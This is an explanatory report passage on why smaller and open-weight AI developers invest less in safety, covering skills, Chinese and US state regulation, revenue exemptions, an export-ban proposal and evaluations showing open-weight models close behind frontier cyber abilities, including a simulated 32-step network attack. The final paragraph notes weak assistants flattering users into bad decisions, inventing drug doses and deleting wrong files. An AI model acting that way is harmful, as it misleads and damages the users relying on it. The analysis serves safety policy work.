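Lack of skill is a weak explanation at this scale. A team that can build one of the best open-weight models can surely fine-tune it on refusals, and the index's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba credit for having dedicated safety teams. Lack of skill is more plausible at a company of 30 people whose engineer has to learn on the job, but the extra months of salary are also a cost. Some skills are so scarce that even a company with money can't quickly get them, such as judging whether an answer about a virus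 is both correct and dangerous.

Some developers disagree about what a model should refuse. The Future of Life Institute, which ranked Mistral last, says the company's leaders consistently play down the most extreme risks. It describes Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek as mostly following what Chinese regulation requires. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess risks based on a model's capabilities. A developer that treats those rules as its standard could work hard on the content its users see and do very little about exploits or pathogens. NIST reports that CAISI found censorship in DeepSeek's models' answers, so a developer may well train refusals carefully for subjects its government cares about.

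### Laws that exempt smaller firms

American state laws require less of smaller developers by design. California's SB 53 applies some of its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, only to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Illinois' SB 315 also has a revenue threshold. The invented company's revenue is far below California's threshold. Z.ai would also have been exempt based on its 2025 revenue, but CAISI reports that its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. At that pace, it would pass $500 million in 2028.

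Revenue-based exemptions make sense for duties with a large fixed cost, such as paying for an outside audit, but less so for recording which tests a developer ran. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger when a company gives its model away, because millions of people can download a model that earns no revenue.

The companies covered by these laws publish more. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, while the other four companies had none. But one of those four, Mistral, is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules anywhere, so a law is evidently not enough to make a company publish a framework. Publishing one also doesn't guarantee good safety practices, as xAI did so and still got an F overall.

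China provides stronger evidence that government pressure matters. In October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. By November, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive abilities, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its new flagship model. A sudden fall in the price of safety work cannot explain why several companies changed course within the same few weeks.

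The proposal was not the only cause. Z.ai had already decided in August to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tencent's chief AI scientist has said publicly that models' cyber abilities will become strong enough to do real harm, so opinion inside the companies may also be changing. Some of the changes must also have been under way before October, because retraining a large model takes time.

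### Whether weaker models need less protection

The best open-weight models are not very far behind the frontier, which weakens the argument that smaller developers can leave things out because their models are weaker and need less protection. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes a British government test of 70 cyber tasks, from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. On another test, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

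The estimated delay is somewhat longer for general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December 2025. In a separate evaluation, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leaders.

Being four to eight months behind the leading companies gives a developer very little reason to skip a safeguard altogether. If a leading company needed it for last winter's model, an open-weight developer probably needs it this summer. Anthropic already considered classifiers that block help with biological and chemical weapons necessary for Claude Opus 4, which is weaker than both models that GLM-5.2 matched on the cyber tests.

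Measuring the gap in months can also understate the difference in ability, because the leading models sometimes improve in jumps. On the exploit benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's July report, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced two months before GLM-5.2, scored 57%. Kimi K3 gained full control of the target program in none of the benchmark's 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20.

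A model can be well behind the leaders and still be dangerous. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself once someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company. Ding and Anderson also cite a report by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

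The defence is much stronger for developers whose models aren't among the best open-weight ones. A university's 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to help an attacker with any task better than GLM-5.2 would, and anyone can download GLM-5.2. The same is true of the invented company's assistant if its training adds no dangerous skills. In that case, paying biosecurity specialists before every release would be poor value.

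Weak models can still have everyday faults. A weak assistant can flatter a user into a bad decision or invent a drug dose, and it may well invent doses more often than a stronger model would. An agent that does badly on a hacking test can still misread an instruction and delete the wrong files.
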